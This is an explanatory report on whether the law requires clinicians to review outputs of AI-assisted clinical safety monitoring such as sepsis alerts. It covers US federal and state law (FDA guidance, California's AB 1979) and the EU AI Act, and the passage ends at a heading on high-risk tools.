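# Human review of AI-assisted clinical safety monitoring: the law, hospital practice and the case for a legal duty

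## What is AI-assisted safety monitoring, and what counts as human review?

AI-assisted clinical safety monitoring is the use of software to scan patient data or incident reports for signs of harm or impending harm, and alert someone to them. Some tools monitor individual patients and estimate, for example, who is about to develop sepsis or which prescription could be dangerous. Others search records from many hospitals for failing services. Most American hospitals now use some predictive software, and England's National Health Service (NHS) has started to run monitoring systems nationally.

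The bedside tools are a type of clinical decision support system, which is software that gives a prediction, classification or recommendation to inform a decision about a patient's care. An output is any single result from the software, such as a risk score, an alert or a label on an incident report. Whether the law should require a person to review these outputs depends partly on what "review" means. People use the word for at least three different arrangements, all of which appear in the history of a single sepsis warning.

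### From the patient record to the bedside

Sepsis is a disordered response to infection that can damage organs and kill. Fluids and antibiotics work best when given early, but the early signs of sepsis vary between patients and are easy to miss. In December 2022 UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system, began using a sepsis warning system called COMPOSER in two emergency departments. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps from data to treatment.

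Every hour, the software collects each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, existing illnesses and current medicines. A neural network, a program that has derived its own rules from past records, uses these to score the risk that sepsis will begin within the next four hours. To reduce false alarms, the developers designed the program to mark a case "indeterminate" if the data differ too much from the records it was trained on.

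The hospital then has to choose a threshold, the score at which the software raises an alert. The alert appears when a nurse opens the patient's chart and shows the main reasons for the score. The nurse can reply that they suspect no infection, that treatment or tests are already under way, or that they will notify the doctor immediately. A nurse who chooses the last reply can message the doctor from inside the alert, and the two discuss the patient's care.

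The San Diego team sent the alert to nurses because nurses open charts often, whereas an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients at once and may not open the right chart in time. If no nurse opens a chart, however, it produces no alert. A nurse's reply of "no infection suspected" silences the alert for eight hours, and either of the other replies silences it for twelve.

In the first five months, the software raised about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses answered more than half by promising to notify the doctor and closed about 5.9% without a reply. Patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse promised to notify the doctor. For an 80-year-old man with a given level of illness, Boussina and colleagues' statistical model gave an expected wait of 7.7 hours after that reply and 14.5 hours after "no infection suspected". This difference does not prove that notifying the doctor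 shortened the wait, because nurses had reason to do so for the patients who looked most clearly infected.

### Thresholds and false alarms

Sensitivity and positive predictive value measure how well an alert picks out the right patients. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the alert flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition.

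*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between sensitivity and positive predictive value. The study covered 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston that used the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial score built into the patient-record software. Sepsis occurred in 5,433 visits. The software raised an alert in 2,253 of those and none in the other 3,180. It raised alerts in 7,183 visits in total. Sensitivity was 41% (2,253 of the 5,433 visits with sepsis), and positive predictive value was 31% (2,253 of the 7,183 visits with an alert).

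Both figures depend on the time window used to count an alert as correct, so a vendor or hospital that quotes either one without the window leaves out information needed to interpret it. When Ostermayer and colleagues counted only sepsis that began within six hours after the alert, sensitivity fell to 14.7% and positive predictive value to 7.6%.

A hospital can raise sensitivity by lowering the threshold, but this causes more false alarms. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured this trade-off for a newer version of the Epic score at the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system in the north-eastern United States. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of 198,494 visits. At a threshold of 9 out of 100, the score flagged 82.4% of the septic patients, and 11.4% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. At a higher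 threshold, it flagged about 60% of the septic patients, and about 20% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. For 10,000 visits, those rates give roughly the following numbers.

| Per 10,000 visits | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 294 | 294 |
| Patients flagged | 2,120 | 880 |
| Sepsis cases found | 242 | 176 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 52 | 118 |
| False alarms | 1,878 | 704 |

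The lower threshold finds 66 more patients with sepsis and raises about 1,170 more false alarms, or about 18 for each extra patient found. Patients with sepsis tend to score higher, but the two groups' scores overlap, so a threshold low enough to include the less obvious cases also includes many people who are ill with something else. Patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by more than thirty to one, so flagging even a modest share of them produces far more false alarms than true ones.

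Other conditions show the same pattern. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (2025) reports on a score that predicts deterioration from any cause. Raising its threshold from 93 to 97 increased positive predictive value from 9.0% to 14.2% but reduced sensitivity from 51.8% to 38.6%.

A hospital also cannot simply copy another's threshold. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that the Epic score threshold that caught 60% of septic patients was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (2026) recommends that hospitals choose the threshold with their intensive-care beds and workforce in mind, so the choice is as much a management decision as a technical one.

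Too many false alarms lead to alert fatigue, in which staff pay less attention to alerts because most prove unimportant. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) cites a deterioration alert at two Duke University hospitals in North Carolina that fired more than 175,000 times in a year. Some patients set it off over 100 times in a day, and nurses ignored 86% of the alerts.

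Hospitals often respond by muting repeat alerts for some hours, as San Diego did, but muting may make the software worse at separating patients who will develop sepsis from those who will not. In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) simulated an eight-hour mute on the Epic score. On a measure of this ability, where 0.5 is no better than chance, the result fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They think the likely reason is that an early false alarm silences the software during the hours when the patient does become septic.

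### Other kinds of monitoring

General deterioration scores warn that a patient is getting worse, whatever the cause. Hospitals across NHS England use one called NEWS2 for adults. It relies on vital signs. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) points out that it leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results. A NEWS2 score of 7 or more calls for an emergency response, according to *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours*.

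*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared six scores over 362,926 patient encounters. eCART, a machine-learning score, performed best, but the original NEWS score, which a nurse can calculate without a computer, outperformed the other two AI scores. A law that applied only to "AI" would therefore exclude NEWS while covering two weaker tools that do the same job.

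Drug-interaction software compares a new prescription with the patient's other medicines and warns the prescriber of dangerous combinations. Some hospitals give pharmacists a ranked list of patients instead of a pop-up alert. Amusa and colleagues describe one, PARADE, that continually reorders patients by their risk of harm from medicines. Fall-detection systems use bed sensors, cameras or wearable devices to alert staff when an at-risk patient tries to get up or falls.

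Infection surveillance searches laboratory results and prescriptions for infections, often to count them. For instance, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's Adult Sepsis Event definition identifies cases from cultures, antibiotics and signs of organ failure in the record. The definition is meant for tracking sepsis across hospitals, so an error in one case affects the statistics but not that patient's treatment.

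Software can also sort incident reports, the accounts that staff write after an error or a near miss. It labels each report by type or severity so that the safety team can read the most serious ones first. If a serious report is labelled wrongly, the team may read it last.

National searches look for failing services. In *World-first AI system to warn of NHS patient safety concerns* (2025), the UK government announced a system that could scan hospital databases for patterns of abuse, serious injury and death. If it raises a concern, the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English health services, is to send a team. The first part of the programme, the Maternity Outcomes Signal System (MOSS), looks for higher than expected rates of stillbirth, neonatal death and brain injury.

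According to NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025), an amber signal means 95% confidence that a rise is real, and a red signal means 99%. The maternity unit must then carry out a safety check within eight working days and share its actions with regional and national teams. MOSS uses a cumulative sum chart, an established statistical method that adds up small departures from the expected rate until the total crosses a limit, although the government labels it "AI". NHS England reports that MOSS would have produced signals at units in East Kent, Shrewsbury and Telford, Leeds and Nottingham, all of which later had serious incidents. This is encouraging about its sensitivity, but the announcement gives no figure for how many sound units MOSS would also have flagged, so its positive predictive value remains unknown.

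### Three arrangements called human review

Case-by-case review means a qualified person examines each output before anyone acts on it. Retained authority means a clinician is free to disagree with an output, whether or not they examine it. System-level oversight means people check the tool's performance across many patients, before and during use, rather than examining each output.

The San Diego nurses carried out case-by-case review. A nurse read each alert and decided whether to involve a doctor, so a high score did not start treatment by itself. COMPOSER scored patients every hour, but the nurses received alerts only for scores above a threshold. Boussina and colleagues had set that threshold for 80% sensitivity, so they could expect about one septic patient in five to score below it, and reviewing every alert does not help those patients.

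Checking every score would be unworkable because the Epic model produces one every 15 minutes, or 96 per patient per day. A law requiring review of "each output" would have to specify which outputs it covers.

Nurses who closed alerts without a reply retained the authority to decide whether to call the doctor, even though they may not have considered the warnings at all. The Duke nurses had the same authority when they ignored 86% of their alerts. A hospital can therefore truthfully say that its clinicians have the last word even if they hardly look at the alerts. MOSS, by contrast, requires staff to investigate every signal, even one their unit thinks is mistaken.

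San Diego also had system-level oversight. Before the launch, a group of doctors reviewed individual COMPOSER outputs in real time during a silent trial. They did this to judge the tool, not to treat patients, and the team adjusted the algorithm in response. After the launch, staff calculated sensitivity and positive predictive value every two weeks and watched for unusual changes in the incoming data. They planned to retrain the model if its performance fell below set limits.

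At Mass General Brigham, this kind of oversight existed without the other two. During the study by Dutta and colleagues, the software stored its scores in the record but did not show them to clinicians. The investigators could measure its accuracy over almost 200,000 visits, but nurses had no alerts to examine or reject. A hospital could also do the opposite, having nurses judge every alert from a sepsis tool without ever working out how many septic patients the tool misses. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients.

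The amount of work a duty would create depends on the tool and its alert threshold. A San Diego nurse received fewer than two alerts a month and had time to think about each. With the lower threshold at Mass General Brigham, staff would have had to assess more than one visit in five. The time available for review also varies. A fall alarm leaves no time for a second opinion before someone goes to the bed, whereas a maternity unit has eight working days to look into a signal. The legal question is therefore which of the three, if any, the law should require, and for which tools.

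## What does United States law require?

No federal statute requires a clinician to review the outputs of AI-assisted safety monitoring. Federal law mainly regulates the software as a product and leaves the states to govern how hospitals, doctors and nurses use it. In September 2026 California enacted a law on how they use it. The law requires hospitals to protect clinicians' retained authority but does not require anyone to examine an output, although an earlier draft came much closer to doing so.

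### The federal exemption for decision-support software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can count as a device. The maker of a device may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. In December 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support systems through the 21st Century Cures Act. Software must meet four criteria to qualify, which FDA (2026) interprets in a guidance document called *Clinical Decision Support Software*:

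1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
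4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

The fourth criterion is a condition on the software, although it resembles a rule requiring human review. It depends on what the maker intends the product to allow, regardless of what a clinician later does with it. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling include the intended use, the data the program needs, and a plain description of how the developers built and tested the algorithm. The output should also show the clinician the relevant facts about the patient, including any missing data.

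One FDA example is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Although doctors have enough time to consider its suggestions, the FDA treats it as a device because the maker has not adequately disclosed the inputs, the make-up of the training data or the variables behind each suggestion. If the maker disclosed all this, the program could meet the fourth criterion even if a particular doctor never read it.

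Software that fails a criterion is a device, but that status does not create a duty of review either. The resulting obligations fall mainly on the software's maker. The guidance gives the FDA's current reading of the statute and is not binding.

Under these criteria, some of the monitoring tools described earlier are devices and others are not. The FDA lists drug-interaction warnings as exempt, provided the prescriber can review the basis for them. Software that uses hourly pulse and blood-oxygen readings to warn of deterioration is a device, partly because the FDA regards repeated readings of this kind as a "pattern". Routine vital signs taken at separate visits generally do not count as a pattern. Software that sorts incident reports is probably exempt under a different provision of the Cures Act, which covers administrative support of a health facility.

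### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a correction on 29 January. It still reads the third criterion as covering recommendations that inform a professional's judgement, so a program that gives one specific diagnosis or instruction instead of a list of options fails it. However, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements for such a program where only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets all the other criteria.

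This policy can apply to a program that recommends one antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. National Law Review notes that the FDA has not explained how it will judge whether a recommendation was the only appropriate one.

The other change concerns software for time-critical decisions, which the 2022 guidance treated as failing the third criterion. The FDA removed that limit in January 2026, and commentators differed over how much this changed. National Law Review noted that the FDA had removed most of the wording, but that at least one passage still applied the limit under the third criterion, perhaps through an oversight. The law firm Covington concluded in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the overall approach was unchanged, because the FDA had added the limit to the fourth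 criterion.

The FDA's text supports Covington. The reissued guidance deletes a leftover reference to time-critical decisions, and its discussion of the fourth criterion excludes software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision". The FDA reasons that the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence would have been right. In a March presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirmed that urgency still counts under the fourth criterion.

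A sepsis alert therefore remains a device. The guidance gives the example of software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition, "such as stroke or sepsis", and alerts a professional. The software fails the third criterion because it gives a specific diagnostic output, and the fourth because its alarm supports a time-critical decision. The new policy on single answers does not cover the alert, since it applies only to software that meets every other criterion.

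Paired examples in the guidance show how much urgency matters. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and one blood test, but it does intend to regulate the same program if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Likewise, the non-enforcement policy covers a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, but not one that uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and guides immediate escalation of care.

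As Covington notes, the FDA still has not defined "time critical". COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis tool, predicts sepsis four hours ahead, so it surely counts as time critical. It is less clear whether the term covers a list that ranks patients by their risk of harm from medicines, for a pharmacist to work through during the day.

The FDA's reasoning bears on human review more generally. When a clinician has too little time to check a recommendation, the FDA regulates the product rather than telling the clinician to check more carefully.

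Federal law puts one relevant duty on hospitals themselves. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes, and in 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued regulations applying the ban to decision-support tools. According to a California Legislature analysis, a hospital must make reasonable efforts to identify uses of these tools that may promote bias, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. This is system-level oversight, but it covers only bias, so a tool that missed sepsis equally often in every group of patients could satisfy the rule.

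### How California's AB 1979 changed

Under existing California law, only a licensed natural person may practise medicine, as the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains. Doctors may use AI tools but must meet the standard of care, which is the skill and care that reasonably careful doctors would ordinarily use in the same circumstances. A doctor who followed an obviously wrong alert could therefore already be in breach. However, the standard applies to the doctor's conduct and does not specify how a hospital should organise the use of its software.

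Assembly Member Mia Bonta wrote Assembly Bill 1979 (AB 1979) to regulate hospitals and other providers directly. The California Nurses Association, a union, sponsored it. Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026) describes the text of 19 March 2026, which banned hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from using AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgement. Deciding whether a patient may have sepsis requires such judgement, so the ban could have removed sepsis alerts even from hospitals where a nurse checked every alert. The California Hospital Association objected that it would disrupt predictive alerts already built into patient-record software.

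Successive summaries of the bill in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show that lawmakers first narrowed the ban to AI that would "replace" professional judgement. On 23 April they replaced the ban with two requirements for hospitals. No clinical decision could rest solely on the output of a clinical decision support system, and a licensed professional had to exercise independent judgement when reviewing and approving a decision based on an output.

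The April text came close to requiring case-by-case review. If a doctor started antibiotics because of a sepsis alert, the hospital would have had to ensure that a professional had first formed an independent view. But the text applied only to decisions based on an output. The San Diego nurses who closed alerts without a reply were not obviously basing any decision on them, so it might not have required the nurses to consider the alerts at all.

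Lawmakers then amended the bill twice, removing the duty to review. The first change replaced "exercises" with "retains the ability to exercise", so a professional no longer had to use the judgement that the bill protected. The second, on 2 July, deleted the ban on decisions based solely on an output and the words about reviewing and approving. It also reduced the hospital's duty from ensuring a result to taking "reasonable steps" towards it.

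Suppose a doctor follows a sepsis alert without looking at the patient's chart. Under the April text, the hospital would have breached its duty because the decision rested solely on the alert. Under the July text, the hospital has complied if it took reasonable steps to leave the doctor free to decide otherwise. The doctor may still have fallen below the standard of care, but that standard already applied before the bill.

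The California Hospital Association became neutral on the amended bill, according to its *Bill Tracker*. The Assembly accepted the Senate's amendments by 66 votes to 10 on 27 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### What the enacted text covers

GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces the law as enacted. A hospital, clinic or doctor's office must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever the output of a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care. The duty protects nurses and pharmacists as well as doctors, within the limits of what each may lawfully do.

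The law also prohibits a hospital from using AI to direct unlicensed staff in work that legally requires a licence, or from letting AI do such work independently. An alert that prompts a nurse to assess a patient breaks neither prohibition. Software that diagnosed sepsis and ordered antibiotics with no clinician involved would almost certainly break the second.

Legislators narrowed the definition of a clinical decision support system before passing the bill. The July text included any "automated decision system", which covered statistical modelling and data analytics as well as AI. The enacted definition covers only AI systems whose predictions, classifications, recommendations, evaluations or analyses aid clinical decisions about the timing of care, diagnosis or treatment. It excludes tools for tasks such as booking appointments and processing payments. A separate exemption covers documentation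 and communication that involve no professional judgement.

The Medical Board of California quotes the state's definition of AI as a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". A machine-learning sepsis alert or deterioration score fits this definition. A score such as NEWS2 probably does not, because it only adds fixed points for each vital sign. A drug-interaction checker that only looks up pairs of medicines may fall outside the definition for the same reason. California's definition therefore probably leaves out NEWS but covers weaker AI scores.

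The definition also excludes most monitoring that does not inform a patient's care. For example, software that labels incident reports for a safety team or counts infections across a hospital does not normally aid decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

The law is less specific about enforcement. A doctor who violates it falls under the jurisdiction of the Medical Board of California or the Osteopathic Medical Board. If a violation amounts to practising a health profession without a licence, the relevant board may seek an injunction or restraining order. Licensing boards and enforcement agencies keep any other remedies they already have. The law sets no fine for a hospital that fails to take reasonable steps, and does not itself give patients or staff a right to sue.

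An earlier version of the bill put the hospital's duty in the Health and Safety Code (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026), where a breach of the rules on licensed facilities is generally a crime. Lawmakers later moved the duty to the Business and Professions Code, and the final summary of the bill no longer describes the new duties on hospitals as expanding a crime. The Medical Board expected only "minor and absorbable" costs from enforcement and communication, but warned that litigation costs could be major if it sought an injunction.

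### What AB 1979 leaves open

The law does not define "reasonable steps". It sets no minimum time for considering an output, and it neither allows nor prohibits approving outputs in batches. It also does not limit how many alerts one person may handle, or require clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected an alert.

A doctor might open a list of 40 flagged patients and accept the software's suggestion for all of them with one click. The word "ability" can be read narrowly, to mean that the doctor could have disagreed about each patient and chose not to. On a broader reading, a hospital that allows only a few seconds for the list has not preserved the ability, because nobody can exercise judgement on 40 patients in that time. The removal of the April wording favours the narrow reading, because that wording contained a duty to review and lawmakers took it out.

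Staffing raises the same difficulty. If a hospital set a low alert threshold without adding staff, its nurses would have the same legal freedom as nurses who receive few alerts, but much less opportunity to use it. A licensing board would have to decide whether reasonable steps include providing enough staff.

The law probably most affects hospitals that make alerts binding. If a hospital required nurses to start a set treatment whenever the software flagged sepsis, regardless of their own assessment, it would struggle to argue that they retained independent judgement. A protocol that let nurses depart from it if they recorded a reason would be much easier to defend.

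Patients whom the software fails to flag gain little, because it is doubtful that any output has "informed" their care. Clinicians can still diagnose sepsis without the software.

Some descriptions of the new law make it sound broader than it is. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a law firm's summary of the health bills Newsom signed, calls human review part of a new baseline for AI in Californian health care. But it links the explicit requirement of human review to automated employment decisions, which another law, SB 947, covers. Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026) likewise describes limits on the use of AI to dismiss, override or monitor workers. AB 1979 does not require anyone to review a computer's warning about a patient, although a Californian hospital may need a person to review a computer's decision about a nurse's job.

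### The right to override, and the duty to monitor for bias

Newsom vetoed a companion bill that would have protected clinicians who disagree with the software. Assembly Member Liz Ortega's AB 2575 originally required hospitals to tell staff about each decision-support tool and notify them that they could override it, meaning dismiss its output or act against it (April text, described in California Assembly, *AB 2575*, 2026). The notice had to cover workers providing direct patient care, within the limits of their professional role.

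By June, amendments to California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) had removed the override notice. The amended text instead let staff ask for an inventory of the hospital's tools, with a summary of how each one worked and its known limits. It also prohibited employers from punishing a worker "based solely" on overriding an output or relying on one. The worker still had to meet the standard of care. An employer could not have punished a nurse solely for dismissing a sepsis alert after examining the patient, but could still have disciplined a nurse who neglected the patient.

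CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026) summarises the last version of the bill and mentions neither the notice nor the inventory. That version kept the ban on retaliation, which the state's Labor Commissioner would have had to enforce, and gave workers a right to complain to the Commissioner. It also limited the defences that developers and hospitals could use in lawsuits.

The bill's opponents and its author disagreed about the protection for overrides. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* describes the bill as barring action against a worker "even when a patient is harmed". Ortega replied, in Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575 Rage Against the Machine*, that nurses and other providers would still have to follow the standard of care. The June text supports her point about professional duty, but employers had some reason for concern, because when an override harms a patient, a hospital and a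 nurse may well disagree about whether the discipline is for the override alone or for poor care.

Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September, the same day he signed AB 1979. According to Holland & Knight, his veto message praised the bill's goals and urged the legislature to return to them. He therefore did not reject the idea that clinicians should be free to override software.

The veto nevertheless leaves a weakness in AB 1979. A nurse who fears punishment for overriding an alert may not feel free to use her judgement, even if the hospital's written policy allows it. She could argue that a hospital that punishes reasonable overrides has not taken reasonable steps under AB 1979, but AB 1979 gives her no complaint procedure of her own. Under AB 2575, she could have gone to an agency that handles workplace disputes.

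Newsom also signed SB 503, which deals with bias. GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which uses the same definition of a clinical decision support system as AB 1979. Developers and deployers (the organisations that use the tools) must make reasonable efforts to identify systems with a known or foreseeable risk of biased effects. The law counts an effect as biased if it harms someone's care, access to care or health because of a protected characteristic.

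For each system identified, the developer must give the hospital a statement of its intended uses and risks. The developer must also supply documents describing the types of training data, how well those data represent different groups, and how it tested the system. The hospital must then monitor the system regularly and take proportionate steps to reduce the risk of bias. A hospital that built the system for its own use need not write these documents if it already has the information.

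SB 503 therefore imposes a duty of system-level oversight, much like the federal rule under Section 1557. It adds documents that a hospital could use to question a vendor. But it does not require anyone to review individual outputs, and its monitoring duty covers bias, not general accuracy, so a sepsis tool with poor sensitivity for all patients could pass. GovBuddy's summary of the bill mentions annual reports to a state department, but the enacted text does not require them.

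### Texas and Colorado

Texas has a more explicit duty to review, though it applies to records. Senate Bill 1188, passed in 2025, allows a health practitioner to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including to recommend a diagnosis or treatment based on the patient's record. The practitioner must follow the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records when reviewing all records created with AI, and must tell patients about the use of AI.

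This rule works well for documents such as draft notes, which a doctor can read and correct before they enter the chart, but it fits continuous monitoring badly. If every score that the Epic sepsis model stores counted as a record created with AI, a doctor would have to review them all. A more workable reading would apply the rule only to notes and diagnostic reports, but then a warning that never becomes part of such a document might go unreviewed.

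California lets hospitals choose between having a person review AI-written messages to patients and disclosing that AI wrote them. Under AB 3030, a 2024 law, a hospital that uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must add a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. The requirement does not apply if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message, according to the legislative summary of SB 503.

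Colorado's 2024 AI act, Senate Bill 24-205, was to give people the right to appeal adverse decisions from high-risk AI systems, for example about a job, a loan or health care. The appeal had to allow human review where technically feasible. The act made an exception where an appeal would not serve the person's interests, including where delay might endanger life or safety.

The act also exempted organisations covered by the federal health-privacy law, which include almost all hospitals, when an AI recommendation was not considered high-risk and a health provider had to act to carry it out. Many bedside alerts meet the second condition, because nothing happens until a nurse or doctor responds. The exemption therefore treated the clinician's action as a safeguard but did not require the clinician to examine the recommendation. Colorado postponed the act in 2025, before it took effect, so the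 2024 text is more useful as a model of an appeal right than as a guide to hospitals' current duties there.

An appeal would in any case come too late for most safety alerts. Patients who know they have been refused treatment can contest the refusal, but a patient whose sepsis the software missed usually has no decision to appeal and may not know that software was involved.

### Why insurers face a stricter rule

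Several states require a human decision when a health insurer refuses to pay for care. Insurers often decide whether treatment is medically necessary before it is given, and AI can help them sort requests. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. According to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*, Utah's SB 319 requires professionals to base such decisions on independent medical judgement, not AI recommendations.

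Arizona's House Bill 2175, passed in 2025, is stricter about how reviews are done. An insurer's medical director must individually review each denial based on medical necessity, using independent medical judgement and without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. This makes it hard to defend approving denials in batches, which AB 1979 does not address. Arizona's requirement for insurers is close to one that California considered for hospitals in April 2026 and then abandoned.

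One reason is that a denial is a formal decision. It has a date, a recipient and stated grounds, so a state can require a qualified person to take responsibility for it. A sepsis alert is a prompt to look at a patient, and several people may respond in different ways. Often nobody records a decision to accept or reject it.

Delay also has different consequences. Requiring a doctor to review a request before it is denied prevents software from refusing care on its own. The law can still let software approve requests quickly, so the extra work falls on the cases where a mistake would deprive a patient of treatment. Requiring a doctor to review a sepsis alert before anyone acts on it could delay antibiotics. This is a strong reason to treat alerts differently from denials, though it applies only to alerts that call for more care. Software advice that a patient needs no treatment, or can safely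 leave hospital, would be much closer to an insurer's denial, and there would often be time to review it.

Another reason is that an insurer may save money by refusing treatment, and its reviewer usually never meets the patient, whereas a bedside clinician owes the patient a professional duty and can examine him or her. The contrast is incomplete, because a hospital also has financial reasons to use software in place of staff time, but the clinician who receives the alert does not usually profit from accepting it.

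California already required a qualified professional to make medical-necessity denials before insurers began using AI for them, so SB 1120 extended that rule to AI. Hospitals had no equivalent rule for alerts. They relied on licensing law and the standard of care, which set standards for the treatment a patient receives but do not prescribe a procedure for handling each alert.

None of these reasons applies well to a monitoring tool that fails to raise an alert. If staff rely on the software and it misses a septic patient, the patient may go without timely treatment, much as a patient may when an insurer wrongly denies care. An insurer can list its denials and assign each to a doctor, but a hospital has no list of missed cases, so it has to find these errors through system-level oversight.

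### Federal moves against state AI laws

Federal politicians have tried to limit state regulation of AI. A budget bill included a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a proposed federal law that would override state laws conflicting with a national policy.

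An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. To displace AB 1979, Congress would have to pass a law that overrides it, or a court would have to find that it conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. AB 1979 seems less vulnerable to challenge than many AI laws because it governs how hospitals treat licensed professionals, and states have long regulated both hospitals and those professionals. SB 503 may be easier to challenge because it also imposes documentation duties on developers who sell the same software nationwide.

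## What do European Union and English law require?

The European Union's AI Act will require hospitals to have competent people oversee many AI monitoring tools, with authority to overrule the tools. Two English standards already require a clinician to assess the risks of health software before a hospital uses it. None of these rules requires anyone to examine every alert. EU data-protection law comes closest, but it covers decisions that software makes on its own, and most alerts leave the decision to a nurse or doctor.

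### The power to intervene

Most of the duties in the AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern systems it classes as high-risk. The Act divides those duties between the provider, usually the company that developed the tool, and the deployer, here usually the hospital.

The European Union's *Article 14* is addressed to the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the overseer to:

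- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" an output;
- intervene in the system's operation or bring it safely to a halt, for example with a stop button.

The overseer must be able to do all of these things. A company selling a sepsis alert would have to explain the alert's error rates, help nurses interpret its scores, let them dismiss a warning and give the hospital a way to switch the system off. The product could still comply if the nurses then ignored most of the alerts, as they did at Duke.

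Article 14 does require case-by-case review for one technology, remote biometric identification, which includes face recognition on camera footage. With some exceptions, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU lawmakers could therefore have required a check of each output from medical software, but chose not to.

The AI Act is unusual among statutes in mentioning automation bias. It requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Awareness may not be enough, since Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled even doctors trained in AI literacy.

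*Article 26* of the European Union's AI Act sets out the hospital's own duties. The hospital must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It is otherwise free to organise its own resources to carry out the oversight measures the provider indicates.

That freedom lets the provider decide much of what review the hospital must carry out, so case-by-case review can be compulsory for one tool but not for another that does the same job. If the instructions for a sepsis tool require a clinician to examine the patient before acting on any alert, the hospital must arrange this. If a rival product's instructions require only a monthly audit, the AI Act does not require the hospital to arrange an examination.

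The Act's terms "authority" and "support" could prove stronger than California's "reasonable steps". A nurse whose managers punish reasonable overrides has little authority over the software, and one with forty alerts and no time to read them arguably lacks support. The Act defines neither word, so regulators and courts will have to decide whether support includes adequate staffing.

The hospital's other duties include monitoring the system's operation, keeping its logs and reporting serious incidents (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). Breaches of the high-risk rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, although each member state decides how far to fine its public bodies.

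The Act does not require human review of every output, as *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) shows in a case study of a prostate-cancer tool. The software sorts scans into likely cancers, uncertain negatives and confident negatives. It sends the first two groups to a radiologist, but its confident negatives become the final diagnosis without a radiologist reading the scan. The paper lists ten groups of legal duties for such a system. Those on human oversight cover the ability to understand, override and interrupt the software, the choice of overseers, and the monitoring of its operation. None of them requires a person to look at each negative scan.

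### Which monitoring tools are high-risk?

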